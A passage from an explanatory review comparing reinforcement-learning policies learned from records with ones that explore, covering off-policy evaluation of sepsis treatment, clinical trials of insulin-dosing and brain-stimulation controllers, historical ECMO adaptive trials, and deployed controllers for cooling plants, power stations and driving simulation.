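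Importance sampling can produce this result when a few unusual patients happen to survive. A random policy chooses each of the 25 sepsis treatments 4% of the time. If clinicians choose a treatment 40% of the time, a decision to give it gets a weight of 0.1. If they choose it 1% of the time, the weight is 4. After three decisions, a patient who always received the rare treatment has a weight of 64, which is 64,000 times the weight of 0.001 for a patient who always received the common one.

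Other methods can overrate random treatment for a different reason. Luo and colleagues describe a *direct method* that predicts what would happen if the new policy chose only the current treatment and clinicians made every later decision. If each random treatment lowered a patient's chance of survival by 1 percentage point, the method would show a loss of about 1 point, even though a patient who received 12 random treatments in a row would lose about 12 points.

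These results show that some evaluations cannot distinguish learned policies from random treatment, so a high score on such an evaluation is not evidence that a policy works. They don't show that learned policies are worse than random treatment. Luo and colleagues also recommend comparing learned policies with simple models that imitate clinicians. If an imitation model scores as well as the learned policy, reinforcement learning has added complexity without measurable benefit.

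Rhee's study also found that, in about 450 training runs, the learners' own estimates of their improvement were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The gap is a good reason to ignore a learner's own estimates, although neither method can remove confounding by variables missing from the state.

### Flagging treatments to avoid

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses records to identify treatments that make death more likely, a more modest goal than finding the best treatment. It defines a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. If a treatment leads to a dead end with probability at least λ, a policy may choose that treatment with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, a policy could choose a treatment with a 70% chance of leading to a dead end no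 more than 30% of the time.

One network received a reward of −1 for death, with no other rewards and no discounting. If its values are accurate, a Q of −0.7 for a treatment means that the patient has a 70% chance of dying after it, even with the best possible care from then on. Another network received a reward of +1 for recovery, so its Q is the highest achievable chance of recovery. When both networks estimate that a patient's chances would be poor after a particular treatment, doctors have a reason to reconsider it.

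This approach suits hospital data because it can warn about treatments that clinicians often gave, without having to recommend any they never tried. In sepsis records, it identified apparent dead ends and treatments that its rule would have discouraged.

The network can still warn against a treatment that is a sign of dying rather than its cause. Doctors give the highest vasopressor doses to patients whose blood pressure is collapsing, so many deaths will come shortly after those doses. If the state does not fully describe the collapse, the network will attribute the deaths to the drug, and a doctor who followed the warning would withhold treatment from the patients who need it most. The network can also miss dangers. Its estimates assume the best possible care later on, so if it overrates an untried rescue treatment, it will underestimate the risk of the current treatment.

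### Choosing what to test

A retrospective study is most useful for deciding which treatment to test, and in which patients. In OVISS, the share of patients who received vasopressin ranged from 20% to 48% across the external datasets. Differences in illness may explain some of this variation, but the variation also suggests that doctors disagree about when the drug helps. That disagreement makes a randomized trial of the drug easier to justify.

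Researchers can also use the estimates to judge roughly how large a trial would have to be. If earlier vasopressin really lowered mortality from 41% to 36%, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The learned diuretic policy is useful mainly for narrowing down which patients a trial needs to enroll. A trial of PROP-RL in all eligible patients would need roughly 35,000 patients per group to detect the estimated fall in mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%. A trial restricted to patients who enter the two disputed states would need about 1,800 per group, because the estimated fall there is larger, from 3.8% to 2.2%. Both figures assume that the estimates from the records are correct. If confounding has doubled the apparent benefit, trials of these sizes would probably miss the real benefit, and detecting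 it would take about four times as many patients.

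## Trials on patients: policies learned from records and algorithms that explored

Very few policies learned from records have reached a trial in people. Frost and colleagues list three among their 50 offline studies. One system doses insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, one adjusts electrical stimulation of the brain in Parkinson's disease, and one plans exercises for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The three trials treated 36 people in total.

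Only the insulin system learned without any experiments on patients. The brain-stimulation controller learned partly from random settings tried on the patients themselves, and the exercise app sometimes picks an option that looks second best to test it. Both count as offline because they learn from stored data, but patients in both cases received exploratory treatment.

### Insulin doses for 16 patients

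Wang and colleagues trained the insulin system, RL-DITR, by letting it experiment on a computer model of patients. They built the model from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. One neural network learned to predict a patient's glucose from past readings and insulin doses, and another learned to propose doses. They trained the second network to favour both recorded doses that had worked well and new doses that the model predicted would work well, while staying close to what clinicians had prescribed.

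The glucose predictions, made up to a day ahead, were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL), about a third of the width of the target range (6.1 mmol/L). With an error of that size, a low level of 3.4 mmol/L could be predicted as 5.5, which is within the target range. This is a good reason to have a physician check each dose.

The researchers first compared the system's doses for 40 past patients with those of 15 physicians, using the judgement of three specialists as the standard. The system's doses differed from the specialists' by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then compared its plans with the treatment that patients at another hospital had received, without knowing which was which, and preferred the system's plan about 65% of the time. Both tests measure whether experts approve of the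 advice, so they can catch absurd doses but not mistakes that the experts share.

Next, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside and decided whether to use them. When they repeated the review after working with it for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, noticeably more than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, which is welcome if the advice is good but also makes physicians less likely to catch bad advice.

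In the final stage, 16 patients received doses from the system for up to five days. A physician confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) in the last 24, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%.

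The trial had no comparison group, and hospital treatment normally lowers glucose in patients admitted for high glucose. To calculate how many patients they needed, the researchers assumed from earlier studies and their own past patients that clinicians would lower average glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L from 11 mmol/L. The reduction with the system was also 2.5 mmol/L. The system seems to have done about as well as ordinary care, which is encouraging, but the result gives no reason to think the system did better.

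No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. But with only 16 patients, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases even if each patient's true risk over such a stay were 17%.

### A randomised comparison with senior physicians

The best evidence so far comes from a larger trial, reported by Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to have their insulin doses set by either software or senior physicians for five days. The patients did not know which group they were in, but the physicians did.

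| | Software | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Average glucose before breakfast (mg/dL) | 131 | 142 |

The trial tested whether the software was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 6 percentage points of time in range, about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the software's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The software could plausibly be worse by about 39 minutes a day, which is within the margin, or better by nearly two hours.

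Ying and colleagues call the software an insulin clinical decision support system and refer to earlier work for its design. It is very probably RL-DITR, because the two papers share several authors and a hospital, and the earlier work they describe also included a comparison with physicians on past cases, followed by a small feasibility trial. If so, this is a randomised trial of a reinforcement learner, but that conclusion rests on matching the descriptions. Frost and colleagues list the 16-patient study but not this trial, so counting it would bring the total to four trials of three systems.

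Ying and colleagues present the 16-patient feasibility trial as earlier work, but they began screening patients for their own larger trial in October 2021, about nine months before the feasibility trial started. If both trials used the same software, the feasibility trial can't have served as a safety check before the larger one began.

Physicians reviewed the software's doses on morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). Patients received about ten recommendations each, so if the eight rejections were spread at random, about 90% of patients received every dose as recommended. At the adoption rate of the 16-patient trial, about 36% would have. The randomised trial is therefore much closer than the 16-patient trial to a test of the software's own doses, and is less affected by partial adherence, which can make a combination of two policies worse than either. But physicians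 may have rejected the eight most dangerous doses, so the result does not show that the software would be safe without their review.

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 75 patients in the software group, the true risk could still be as high as about 4%. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and anyone due to have surgery, who are often the hardest patients to dose. The result is more impressive because the software was compared with senior physicians who each had over ten years' experience in endocrinology. A general ward without such specialists might gain more from the software, but its staff might also be less able to spot a bad dose.

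### Random settings in a brain implant

In deep brain stimulation, electrodes implanted in the brain deliver small electrical pulses that reduce the tremor and slowness of Parkinson's disease. Standard devices deliver pulses of fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as slurred speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a controller that adjusts the strength every two seconds and tested it on four patients.

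The state is the last 20 seconds of beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse. The action a is a fraction of the strength that clinicians had chosen for the patient, from 0 (off) to 1 (full strength). The reward is −0.3a if beta activity stays below a threshold and −1 − 0.3a if it does not. If beta activity is below the threshold at full strength, switching to half strength raises the reward from −0.3 to −0.15 if it stays there, but lowers it to −1.15 if it doesn't. The controller therefore learns to save energy only when beta activity stays below the threshold.

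Records from standard devices contain no examples of other strengths, so the researchers began with a controller that chose strengths at random, between a lower limit set for safety and the clinicians' level. Later they added data from the learned policies. Each patient came in about once a month, and between visits the researchers trained new policies on all the data collected so far and used off-policy evaluation to choose the most promising policies for the next visit.

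The learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy than standard stimulation. On most measures of symptoms and brain activity, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two treatments. They interpret this as evidence that the treatments worked equally well, but a trial with four patients and short sessions could easily miss a real difference. Ying and colleagues' method is stronger because they chose in advance how much worse the software could acceptably be and then ruled out a larger loss.

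Several features kept the experiments low-risk. The controller could never exceed the stimulation strength that clinicians had already found acceptable for the patient. If it chose too low a strength, symptoms could return, but it could raise the strength two seconds later. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes under close clinical supervision. Clinicians also set standard devices by trial and error, so the patients were used to some experimentation. The trial's five outcome measures did not include how often the supervisors stepped in.

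### An app that sometimes tries the second-best exercise plan

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, trained an app on bladder diaries from 150 men. The app recommends pelvic floor exercises and times to drink and urinate. For example, it might add 15 minutes of exercise for someone who completes the programme but still leaks urine.

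The app learned the values of its recommendations entirely from the diaries, but in use it explores with the ε-greedy rule. The alternatives it tries all lie within preset safety ranges, and a few extra minutes of exercise are unlikely to hurt anyone. Clinicians review recommendations when the model is uncertain or the patient has complex medical problems, and they can change the programme themselves. The study measured symptoms and use of the app, but not how often clinicians made changes.

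Sixteen men used the app for three months. The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four, and the amount of urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 grams to 3.5. But the study had no comparison group, and 11 of the men had had surgery only one to three months earlier. Fan and colleagues note that incontinence after this surgery typically lasts three to 12 months, which means many of the men would probably have improved without the app. They describe the results as exploratory.

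The reward also leaves out leakage, the outcome patients care about most, because leakage responds too slowly and unevenly to guide each decision. The reward instead measures whether patients complete their tasks and stay engaged, and it penalizes abrupt changes. A learner could therefore score well by recommending exercises so easy that everyone finishes them, even if they do little good.

### Other recent trials

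*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials found in a search up to July 2026, including Ying and colleagues' trial. None of the trials reported an increase in severe hypoglycaemia or other serious adverse events. The review covers many kinds of software, from conversational systems to automatic pumps, so this result doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning in particular is safe.

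One of the seven tested a policy that imitates an existing controller. AIDANET replaces a conventional insulin algorithm with a small neural network, which cuts storage from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial systems for another. Their average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 with their usual systems. Since the network reproduces the original algorithm almost exactly, any real advantage probably came from that algorithm and not from the learning.

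### Newborns and an urn

Doctors used algorithms to explore treatments on patients long before modern reinforcement learning. In the most disputed example, reported in 1985, Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The patients were newborns whose lungs were failing and who were likely to die on conventional treatment.

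The researchers wanted to give as few babies as possible the worse treatment, so they used a rule called *randomised play-the-winner*. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A random draw decides each baby's treatment. If the baby survives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other.

The first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, so the next baby had a 75% chance of ECMO, and each further survivor raised that chance. In all, 11 babies received ECMO and survived, and only the second baby received conventional treatment.

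The rule worked as intended, but critics objected that a single baby made a very weak comparison group. If ECMO made no difference and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, there was a one-in-12 chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment. The baby on conventional treatment might also have been sicker than the rest. Other critics argued that doctors who already believed ECMO saved lives should not have left any baby's treatment to chance.

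A trial in Boston, reported in 1989, assigned treatments at random until four babies in one group had died. By then, four of the ten babies on conventional treatment had died, and none of the nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and one died. The trial also caused a dispute over consent, because the researchers asked parents for permission only if their baby had been assigned to ECMO. The other parents did not know their babies were in an experiment.

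The evidence still did not settle the question, so a British trial randomised 185 babies in equal proportions. Its organisers stopped recruitment early when the benefit became clear. In the results, published in 1996, 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. If the ECMO death rate had applied to both groups, about 24 fewer babies would have died. The Michigan design had protected the babies in its own trial, but it left so much doubt that other doctors felt justified in running a much larger trial.

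### Adaptive trials with more safeguards

Modern *response-adaptive* trials also assign more patients to treatments that are doing well, but they usually start with near-equal assignment so that no group is too small to be useful. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in patients with severe pneumonia, is a *platform trial*, meaning that researchers can add and drop treatments while it runs. It compares treatments in several categories at once, and researchers can change the chance of being assigned each treatment after scheduled analyses. Doctors can keep a patient out of a comparison if they think one of the options would be wrong for that person.

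During the COVID-19 pandemic, the trial tested tocilizumab and sarilumab, two drugs that dampen inflammation. In 2021 its investigators reported that 27% of critically ill patients given one of the drugs died in hospital, compared with 36% of those who received neither. Doctors had disagreed about whether the drugs would help, and confounding by indication would have made the question hard to settle from hospital records.

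Changing the chances of assignment during a trial can reintroduce bias. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, and survival rises from 60% to 80% during the trial because general care improves. If the trial gives each treatment to 100 early patients, then by chance shifts toward B and gives A to 50 late patients and B to 150, overall survival will be 67% on A and 72% on B. B looks better only because a larger share of its patients arrived late. Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients within the same period, as long as they keep enough patients on A.

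### Apps that randomise their prompts

Some health apps explore much faster because each decision is minor. In a six-week trial reported in 2019, the HeartSteps app chose at random, up to five times a day, whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion to be more active. Suggestions increased steps over the next half hour by about 14% on average, but the effect faded over the weeks. The app sent nothing when it detected that a person was driving. That version used fixed probabilities, while later versions learned from each person's responses when to send a suggestion.

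Oralytics uses a reinforcement learner to decide whether to send messages encouraging people to brush their teeth. It makes two decisions a day for 70 days and keeps the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%. Over the 140 decisions, each person can expect at least 28 messages and at least 28 occasions without one. The learner can therefore keep estimating whether messages help, and researchers can use the recorded probabilities to evaluate other policies afterwards.

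The success of these apps doesn't justify randomising insulin doses in the same way. An unwanted message might annoy someone or make them ignore later ones, but a wrong insulin dose can cause a seizure.

### What made exploration acceptable

The researchers in these trials limited what an algorithm could try. In the pneumonia trial, doctors were unsure which option was better and could exclude patients for whom one was clearly wrong. The ECMO trials were harder to defend because many of the doctors involved had already decided which treatment was better. A learner's uncertainty about an option does not justify testing it if clinicians already know it is dangerous.

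Consent lets patients decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which is why the Boston trial's approach caused such concern. But consent cannot make a reckless experiment acceptable, and it is hard to obtain for each of the hundreds of choices a learner may make. Patients usually agree in advance to a range of treatments instead, so the limits of that range matter a great deal. The brain-stimulation patients, for example, could agree to random strengths knowing that none would exceed their usual setting.

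A stopping rule limits how long a trial can continue with a bad option. It works well when outcomes appear quickly, as in newborns with failing lungs, but less well when harm takes years to appear. It also cannot help patients harmed before the trial stops, so experiments with potentially fatal treatments need stronger evidence beforehand than experiments with reminders. A limit on average losses, as in conservative bandits, does not replace that evidence.

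### The missing comparison

The trials of policies learned from records found no sign of serious harm, but they were short, mostly tiny and closely supervised. The trials of algorithms that explored include far more patients and much stronger evidence about which treatment works. They also include many deaths, mainly because they enrolled people who were already critically ill. Differences in outcomes between the two sets of trials would therefore reflect the patients' illnesses more than the methods of learning.

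The two approaches also overlap. Ying and colleagues were exploring too when they assigned patients at random to software or physicians, but they made only one random choice per patient, between two complete policies that both looked reasonable. An online learner might make a random choice at every dose. Learning from records lets researchers discard many bad policies before a trial, but they still need the trial to find out whether the remaining policy is good.

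No published trial appears to have compared a policy learned only from records with one that continued to explore on patients. A fair test would start both learners from the same records and give them the same dose limits and supervision. One would stay fixed while the other made small random changes, and researchers would count injuries during learning as well as at the end. Such a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe hypoglycaemia from 1% of patients to 2%. Each group would be roughly 30 times as large as the group that received software-recommended doses in the largest insulin trial described here.

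## Deployed systems outside medicine: cooling plants, power stations and driving

Engineers also avoid open-ended trial and error on critical equipment. In a data centre, such experimentation can overheat servers and shut them down (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, 2020). But a plant stays in place for years, so engineers can run a learner and the old controller on the same equipment and compare the results.

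### Cooling two buildings

Large buildings cool their air with water from a plant of chillers, pumps and cooling towers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learner called BCOOLER on two such plants. The existing controller used hand-coded rules to select which machines to run and to give each a *setpoint*, such as a target water temperature.

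The researchers had less than a year of records from these rules, and many settings never changed in that time. A network trained on the records could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand for cooling. However, its predictions often stayed the same when the researchers changed the settings. This made it useless for choosing settings, a fault that ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal.

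The researchers found the fault by testing the network against engineering knowledge. For example, a sound model should predict that running two chillers takes more power than running one when demand is low, and less when demand is high. To fix the fault, they gave the network fewer inputs and trained it only on data that BCOOLER had produced, discarding about ten times as much data from the old rules. They suspect that the settings under the old rules changed together so closely that the network couldn't separate their effects.

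BCOOLER's own data were more varied because it explored in 5% of its decisions. Every five minutes, it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, removed those that broke a limit, and scored the rest:

usual score = −(predicted energy) − uncertainty

exploratory score = −(predicted energy) + uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts that option A will use 100 kilowatts, with an uncertainty of 2, and option B will use 103, with an uncertainty of 10. The usual scores are −102 and −113, so BCOOLER picks A. The exploratory scores are −98 and −93, so it is more likely to pick B. BCOOLER makes 288 decisions in a full day, and about 14 of them would be experiments like this, each lasting only until the next decision.

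BCOOLER could not break the 59 limits that the engineers set on the settings. Another 24 limits applied to results such as water temperature, and meeting those depended on the model's predictions. The building's software also checked each command and could alter it. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted option, the system automatically returned to the old rules. Staff could also switch BCOOLER off at any time.

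For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Both BCOOLER and the old rules met the limits on results most of the time, at about the same rate.

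The researchers had no time to test a version without exploration, so we don't know how much exploration contributed. The savings grew during the test, but this could be due to software fixes and cooler weather rather than learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

### A data centre with no added exploration

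*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that saved energy without experimenting on the equipment. The researchers worked in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, each with 10 or 11 cooling units. Engineers had hand-tuned a separate PID controller for each unit. These controllers had generated 15 to 20 months of records, about 140,000 in one room and 180,000 in the other. The records covered a narrow range of settings, and the researchers report no added exploration.

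The researchers compensated by using physics in the network's design and training. The network links each temperature sensor to the cooling units near it, and training penalises it when its predictions forwards and backwards in time disagree. Training also penalises the policy for departing from the recorded settings. When the researchers removed the penalty for inconsistent predictions on a small test rig, the policy saved less energy. CQL used little energy on the same rig but let the air get warmer than the limit, so a method that is cautious about unfamiliar actions can still be unsafe.

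The reward penalised air above 25°C in the aisles that supply the servers. The data centre's operator first let the policy control four cooling units in each room, then six, then all of them. PID controllers ran the remaining units at each stage. The software also averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without exceeding the temperature limit. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14% to 21%. The 21% figure is weak evidence because it comes from comparing 24 hours in November with a few hours in May. In a fairer test, the policy ran for 14 days and the PID controllers for the next 14, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load. Alternating the two daily, as in the BCOOLER test, would have been better still.

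Engineers can therefore remedy uniform data by adding variation, but they sometimes don't need to. PID controllers react continuously to temperature, so their records probably vary more than those of fixed rules, and the physics of heat is well understood. In some process plants, learners start with existing data and keep learning during operation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes one that controlled acidity in open photobioreactors, which are used to grow algae. It trained on data from a PID controller, then updated its policy daily while running the real system.

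The most famous result in this field, a 40% cut in cooling energy at Google, is harder to interpret. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Better-documented studies use different baselines, measures and test conditions, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out, so the size of the savings they report is a poor guide to which method is best.

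### Advice for power-station operators

Operators of coal-fired power stations adjust valves and air flows with the help of semi-automatic controls, so the existing policy is partly human. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on one to two years of records of this operation (about 1 to 2 million entries per dataset) and deployed it in four Chinese power stations.

The learner did all its exploring in a simulator built from the same records. The researchers discarded simulated results that changed a lot when the inputs were slightly altered, and reduced the reward for results in regions with little data. The training also included limits on pressure, temperature and power output. In use, the policy only recommended settings, and operators made the changes.

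At one station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three levels of power output. A gain of 0.5% would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests each lasted no more than 90 minutes and compared the boiler's efficiency only with its level at the start, so they don't show whether a gain of that size would last.

Success in a simulator may not carry over to the real plant at all. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learner with a rule-based controller. Over 90 simulated days, the learner cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a test on the real system that lasted only three days, its costs were 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rule-based controller, and its supply temperature was off target by 3.5°C instead of 1.1°C.

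### What careful drivers do not record

Records of human driving have a different gap because careful drivers rarely need to recover from mistakes. Suppose a driver drifts towards oncoming traffic once in 100,000 miles. A dataset covering that distance would contain about one example of how to recover, but a policy that copies the driver imperfectly may drift much more often.

*From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compared policies trained on driving data from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The best behaviour-cloning policy predicted each next step accurately but consistently failed in difficult simulated scenes. A policy trained with CQL was much more robust.

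Another remedy is to practise the dangerous scenes in simulation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a policy to maximise

expected return + λ × log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The return comes from practice in the simulator, and λ sets the weight given to imitation. The reward penalises a car for being within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. Near-collisions are rare in the records, so in those situations the policy has to rely mainly on the reward.

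The table shows policies trained on the most difficult 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Training method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with simulated practice | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

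Combining imitation and reward cut failures in the hardest driving scenes by 38% compared with the next best method. But across all scenes it did no better than imitation with simulated practice, and the car covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

These results come entirely from simulation. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not brake to avoid a collision if the car did something new. Of 40 sampled failures of the combined method, 15 were collisions of this kind. The simulator may therefore have made the policy look worse than it was in some scenes, and it could not test how real drivers would respond.

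Recent systems still combine imitation with practice. *AXE* (2026) leaves an imitation policy unchanged and trains an addition about 1% of its size in 1,761 simulated scenes, with a penalty that keeps the result close to the original policy. The resulting system can still drive through a red light, because the planner's training labels omit the state of the traffic lights. *OPTED* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for practice, which is high because the simulator must generate camera images at every step. Its teacher, which doesn't need these images, corrects the driving policy in the states that policy reaches. In theory, this kind of correction stops imitation errors from growing with the square of the number of decisions.

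### How patients differ

| | Industrial plant | Driving | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record show the action taken? | Usually, though software or operators may change a command | Researchers infer steering and acceleration from the car's path | Often not, if it shows only what a doctor ordered |
| Can a fallback take over? | Yes, the old controller or an operator | A rule-based layer can, but the simulated tests had none | Yes, but a dose already given keeps acting |
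| How soon is the result visible? | Minutes to about an hour | Seconds | About an hour for glucose, months for disability |
| Can an error be reversed? | Usually, unless equipment is damaged | Not after a collision | It depends on the treatment and the patient |

Accurate records are the easiest of these advantages to copy. The data-centre policy sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units. An insulin pump can likewise log what it delivers, but no similar log shows whether a patient at home has swallowed a tablet.

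A hospital can also return to its old protocol, but this protects patients less than it protects a building. If BCOOLER lets the water get slightly too warm, the old rules can cool it again. Insulin, however, keeps acting after a nurse stops the infusion, so the hospital has to switch back before glucose reaches a dangerous level, and hourly readings may not give enough warning.

Fast results make learning easier as well as safer. BCOOLER collected about 300 results a day from one plant. A patient with hourly insulin decisions provides 24 a day and may leave within a week, so the learner must combine data from people who respond differently. Alternating treatments is also harder in patients than in buildings. The previous controller's effects on a building cleared within two hours, but a patient with septic shock may be much sicker or healthier by the next day, whichever treatment they receive.

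Small, bounded experiments are a reasonable model for treatments whose effects are quick and reversible, such as half-unit changes to an insulin infusion. BCOOLER's safeguards would be too weak for more dangerous choices, because it relied on predictions to keep results within limits and its engineers accepted occasional violations.

Practice in simulation is also less convincing in medicine than in driving. Simple equations describe a car's movement fairly well, but nobody can reliably predict how an individual patient will respond to an untried dose. Driving data lack emergencies because careful drivers avoid them, whereas hospital records contain plenty because many patients arrive in one. Hospital records often lack evidence about other ways to treat those patients.

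The engineers' checks on their models would transfer well to medicine. Before evaluating an insulin policy, researchers could test whether its model predicts that more insulin lowers glucose. That test could have exposed the error in which four-hour blocks make insulin appear to raise glucose.

Hospitals could also run a policy in *shadow mode*, a stage that *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes for data-centre cooling. The policy receives live data and the software logs its decisions, but the existing controller stays in charge. On a ward, this would show whether the policy recommends absurd doses and how often it disagrees with clinicians, without putting patients at risk from its doses, though it would not show what effect those doses would have had.

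After that, a hospital could widen the policy's control in stages, as the data centre did. If four cooling units perform badly, the others in the room may compensate, but a patient has no such backup. The first stage should therefore cover only decisions where mistakes are easy to correct.
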